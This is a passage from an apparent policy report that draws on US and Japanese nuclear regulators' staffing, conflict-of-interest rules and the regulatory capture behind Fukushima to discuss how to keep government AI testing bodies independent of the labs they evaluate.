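The length of the training is harder to copy. Inspectors who check that nuclear material hasn't gone missing can take more than two years to qualify. On that timetable, people AISI hires for two years would leave before they finished training.

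The NRC also had trouble keeping track of who was qualified. Auditors looked for the records of 148 employees in jobs that required a qualification. They found 85 in the agency's main systems, and managers produced another 15. Of the remaining employees, 41 were still in training, and no one could find records for the other seven. An earlier inquiry had found inspectors in one region checking spent-fuel storage without the proper qualification. In May 2026 the agency said it had brought all its records together (NRC, *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity*, 2026).

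### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigns resident inspectors to work full time at nuclear sites. It had 119 of them at 57 sites, about 4% of its staff, according to *Benchmarking*, the NRC's comparison with other agencies. Each operating plant must have at least two, a requirement the NRC kept when it revised its inspection program in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

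Resident inspectors get to know a plant's equipment and routines far better than visiting inspectors could. They may also come to see problems the way its managers do, so in 1997 the NRC limited each posting to seven years. An NRC inspection manual (2026) also requires residents at fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.

Hanson (2025), then a commissioner, explained in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* that the limit made the jobs harder to fill because it forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, which was better than in earlier years. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff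 Requirements*).

If every resident inspector stayed as long as the rules allowed, the NRC would have to replace 17 of the 119 each year under a seven-year limit and 12 under a ten-year limit. The actual difference is probably smaller, since many inspectors leave before they reach either limit.

The NRC's staff believed that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. They had also found that none of the agencies they compared the NRC with worried about such a loss, though those agencies may not have looked for it. Most of the Energy Department's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career, and in 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit on time at one site to keep posts filled.

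Managers had already been making exceptions. One inspector finished a posting, worked for several years on matters involving the same company, and then became a resident inspector at the company's neighbouring plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this broke no policy. However, it also found that one NRC manual set a flat seven-year limit while another allowed exceptions.

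The EU safety teams that Hungary wants inside frontier labs would raise the same problem. Rotating them would often be easier than rotating nuclear inspectors, because several labs have offices in the same city and testers could change labs without moving house. But a tester who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know about OpenAI's unreleased models, while nuclear inspectors carry few commercial secrets between plants.

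### A list of forbidden shares

The NRC publishes a yearly list of companies whose securities its employees generally may not own. For covered employees, this rule is much simpler than section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts, which depends on what each official works on.

The ban relies heavily on employees' honesty. Within about a year, 11 employees reported that they owned forbidden securities, but nobody knows how many others failed to report theirs. In the cases it had finished investigating, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the employees had broken the rule, but did not find that they had worked on matters involving the companies whose shares they owned or gained much from the shares. Ethics officials made them sell.

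A list of prohibited investments for AI testers would be short if it named only the frontier labs. However, several large listed companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, own stakes in labs or sell them computing power, and many ordinary savers hold their shares. A testing body would have to decide whether to forbid these shares as well, while still allowing diversified funds that contain them.

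### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

Jeffrey Merrifield, an NRC commissioner, left in 2007 for a job that the Shaw Group, an engineering company, had created for him. The watchdog group POGO (2009) obtained hundreds of pages from the inspector general's investigation of his job search. In the two months before he accepted, Merrifield cast two votes that could have benefited companies with which he was discussing jobs:

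- He voted to approve China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, in which Shaw had a financial interest.
- He voted to change the criteria for emergency cooling systems, which would directly benefit Westinghouse, a reactor maker in which Shaw owned a 20% stake.

He was also negotiating with General Electric, and he disregarded advice from the NRC's general counsel.

Merrifield was more careful at first and had a lawyer friend approach employers for him. In his last two months he began contacting them himself, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bush Nuclear Regulator Contacted Potential Employers With Business Before Agency*. He asked the head of one regulated company why he hadn't received a job offer, according to POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws*. He also asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General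 Electric.

One of his staff told investigators that he avoided putting recusals in writing largely because a public records request might reveal his job search. He also left a four-day job-search trip paid for by his future employer off his financial disclosure form. He added the trip after POGO asked for the form in 2009, and said he had left it off by mistake, according to POGO's *Former NRC Commissioner Failed to Disclose $3,000 Trip from Future Employer*.

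The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department. Merrifield told the Washington Post that his job search had not affected any of his decisions. That may be true, but the public had no way to check because he hadn't disclosed the talks. An AI testing body could require staff to report any contact with a lab about a job on the day it happens, and have someone else keep the record of their recusals.

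A company can also influence a regulator without offering anyone a job. In August 2019, nuclear industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to stop a series of experiments on electrical explosions that can start fires in plants. A manager ordered a halt the same day. The managers had not announced or documented the meeting, although the agency's rules required both. The inspector general found that the halt wasted about $437,000 on unfinished experiments. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, which duplicated about $377,000 of the cost.

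AI testers talk to the labs all the time, often to solve ordinary technical problems. Publishing every conversation would be impractical, but a testing body could at least record any request from a lab to delay, change or drop a test.

### Slow hiring, then heavy losses

The NRC was short of staff before 2025. In the year to September 2023, it aimed to hire 400 people but hired 281, and 199 left. It ended the year with 2,722 employees, about 160 fewer than it had budgeted for, and a third of its staff were eligible to retire. These figures come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024).

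The NRC took 148 days on average to hire someone, compared with 101 in the rest of the federal government, and ranked 23rd of 24 mid-sized agencies. Yet federal law exempts most of its jobs from ordinary competitive hiring rules. The auditors blamed a cumbersome process and too few support staff in the personnel office. An exemption for AI testers could have just as little effect if the agency hiring them kept its old procedures or had too few people to process applications.

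It is unclear how much low pay contributed. The NRC recorded 161 candidates who turned down offers that year, but its notes gave no useful explanation for half of them. The agency was better at keeping staff than at hiring them. In the same year 7.4% left, in line with the rest of the government, and the auditors considered its retention efforts effective.

That changed in 2025, when the Trump administration froze most hiring and encouraged federal employees to leave. By mid-April 2026, 510 permanent staff had left the NRC, equal to nearly a fifth of its workforce in September 2023. About two-thirds of them retired. Jennifer Golder, the agency's head of personnel, told the commissioners that senior leaders had retired or left for industry, creating a "knowledge vacuum".

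The government wanted the NRC to do less of some kinds of work. In May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to cut staff and issue licences faster, although his executive order allowed for growth in some areas, such as licensing new reactors. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, together with others made or proposed since 2025, would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justified the cuts mainly by citing the plants' improved performance. With fewer inspections to do, the agency may not need to replace everyone who left, though it can't choose which experts retire.

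By June 2026 the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations that GAO, Congress's audit agency, had given priority a year earlier, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO also lists as open a separate recommendation on hiring and keeping the staff needed to license advanced reactors. Recruitment was on the inspector general's list of the agency's most serious challenges for fiscal year 2025. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, omits it from the list for 2026, even though the agency had just lost hundreds of people.

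### New powers during a hiring freeze

Congress tried to help the NRC recruit by passing the ADVANCE Act in 2024. If the NRC's chair certifies a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, the agency can appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly. It can have up to 210 such appointees at a time, and can hire another 20 a year for terms of up to four years.

The chair can also pay above the normal scale when that scale is too low to attract or keep people, up to level III of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal officials. That limit is about $209,600 in 2026, only $12,400 more than the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200. The act therefore helps the NRC much more with hiring speed than with pay. The same powers would raise the top salary at the government's AI testing center by about 6%, still far below what the labs offer.

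The NRC has had little chance to use these powers. In December 2024 it sent Congress a report on strengthening its workforce, and the hiring freeze began the next month. After the freeze ended in January 2026, the agency advertised jobs to outsiders, some under direct-hire authority. Across all hiring routes, 59 permanent employees joined between January 2025 and April 2026, so the NRC can have filled at most 28% of the 210 places in that time.

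### Japan before the accident

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Like most Japanese civil servants, the ministry's officials changed jobs every two or three years, so an official could move from promoting nuclear power to regulating it and back. Few stayed at NISA long enough to know a plant as well as its engineers did.

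NISA got much of its technical help from a separate public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which also carried out some inspections. That body relied on industry too, and in 2011 it admitted that it had based inspection documents on drafts from companies it was inspecting.

Some officials took jobs with power companies after retiring, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 the ministry counted 68 former officials who had done so over about 50 years, or little more than one a year, excluding those who joined industry associations or equipment makers. A former head of the ministry's energy agency had joined Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, two months before the accident. The hope of such a job may have influenced senior officials, but it doesn't explain why the rest of NISA depended on the companies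 for knowledge.

### What the Japanese parliament's commission found

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a ten-member commission, which published its findings in July 2012. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* lists a seismologist, a chemist and a former chief prosecutor among the members. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, made nine trips to nuclear plants, and surveyed displaced residents and people who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

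The commission blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2012) and called it "man-made". It described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. Its chairman, Kurokawa, later called the disaster a failure of governance rather than of technology and engineering.

The commission based this conclusion on NISA's failure to make TEPCO act, although both had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all power. It also cited a decision in the 1990s by another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, that plants didn't need to prepare for a long loss of power. The Nuclear Safety Commission then asked the power companies to write the justification.

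This evidence shows clearly that the regulators deferred to the industry, but it doesn't show which of their weaknesses mattered most. NISA belonged to the wrong ministry, rotated its staff, had officials who hoped for jobs in industry, and lacked expertise of its own. A regulator that can't check a company's calculations may accept them even if none of its staff want a job at the company. Ten years after the accident, a separate inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) repeated the Diet commission's criticism that TEPCO had a large influence on the regulators.

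### A new agency and the "no return" rule

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. Five commissioners lead the NRA, which is attached to the environment ministry rather than the industry ministry. Its founding law bars staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. This "no return" rule allowed exceptions for compelling reasons during the first five years. The Diet's commission had wanted the rule to apply without exception.

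The rule made joining the NRA a bigger decision, because an ambitious official from the industry ministry could no longer spend two years in nuclear regulation and then go back to energy policy. That probably discouraged some capable people from joining, but those who did had more reason to stay and learn the subject.

The NRA started with fewer than 500 staff, most of them from NISA and other predecessors. In March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had about 400 employees, and its staff rose to about 1,000. The merger brought engineers into the agency that made the decisions. Many of them had worked for reactor makers or power companies, so the NRA got some of its expertise from the industry it was trying to stay independent of.

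Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) was still short of skills in 2016, when a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency told it to attract more competent and experienced staff and improve their training. The NRA sent inspectors to learn from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 2020 it introduced an inspection system modelled on the American one.

In 2024 the NRA rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the rules introduced after the accident. But the NRA still has ties to the industry ministry. By 2022 people who had started their careers at the ministry held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat. That year, news also emerged of unpublicised meetings between the secretariat and ministry officials about letting old reactors run longer. The no-return rule only restricts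 where staff go next, so it doesn't cover their previous jobs or their contact with the ministry.

It is hard to say how much expertise Japan gave up for this independence, because the old regulator had so little of its own. The clearest drawbacks were that fewer officials were willing to join and that rebuilding took several years. Without the 2014 merger, the NRA would have been independent but much weaker technically.

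### How far the comparison with AI goes

The main AI testing bodies have a milder version of NISA's problem, because each belongs to a department or office that also promotes business or innovation. A minister who wants both investment from a lab and an honest test of its model may prefer not to hear bad news. Testers in a more neutral department would face less of this pressure, but they might lose the influence with ministers that AISI uses to attract recruits.

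A Japanese-style no-return rule would achieve less for AI because it covers only transfers within government. Few testers are career civil servants who expect to move to a department's investment team, and the jobs most likely to tempt them are at the labs.

AI testers also depend on companies for information, as NISA did. If testers must accept a lab's own account of what its model can do, keeping them from holding the lab's shares or taking its job offers won't make their judgement independent.

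AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. A reactor may run for 40 years or more, so an inspector who spends two years qualifying can use most of that knowledge for the rest of her career. A two-year course on testing a particular AI model would be out of date before it ended. Statistics and experimental design would still be useful, but testers would need to update their knowledge of models every few months. An AI testing body also can't lose touch with research for as long as the NRC can.

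The other big difference is where the experts come from. Universities teach nuclear engineering, and the US Navy trains people to run the reactors on its submarines and aircraft carriers. The NRC's top staff official, Mike King, served in the Navy. The agency recruits students through summer jobs and a work-study program, and recent graduates through apprenticeships. Many of its recruits have therefore learned the basics without working for a company it regulates.

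Governments have no equivalent supply of people who have trained frontier AI models. They could start to create one by giving universities and public laboratories enough computing power to train large models. Some of the people trained there would still join AI labs, but a testing body could at least recruit experienced people who would not be judging a former employer.
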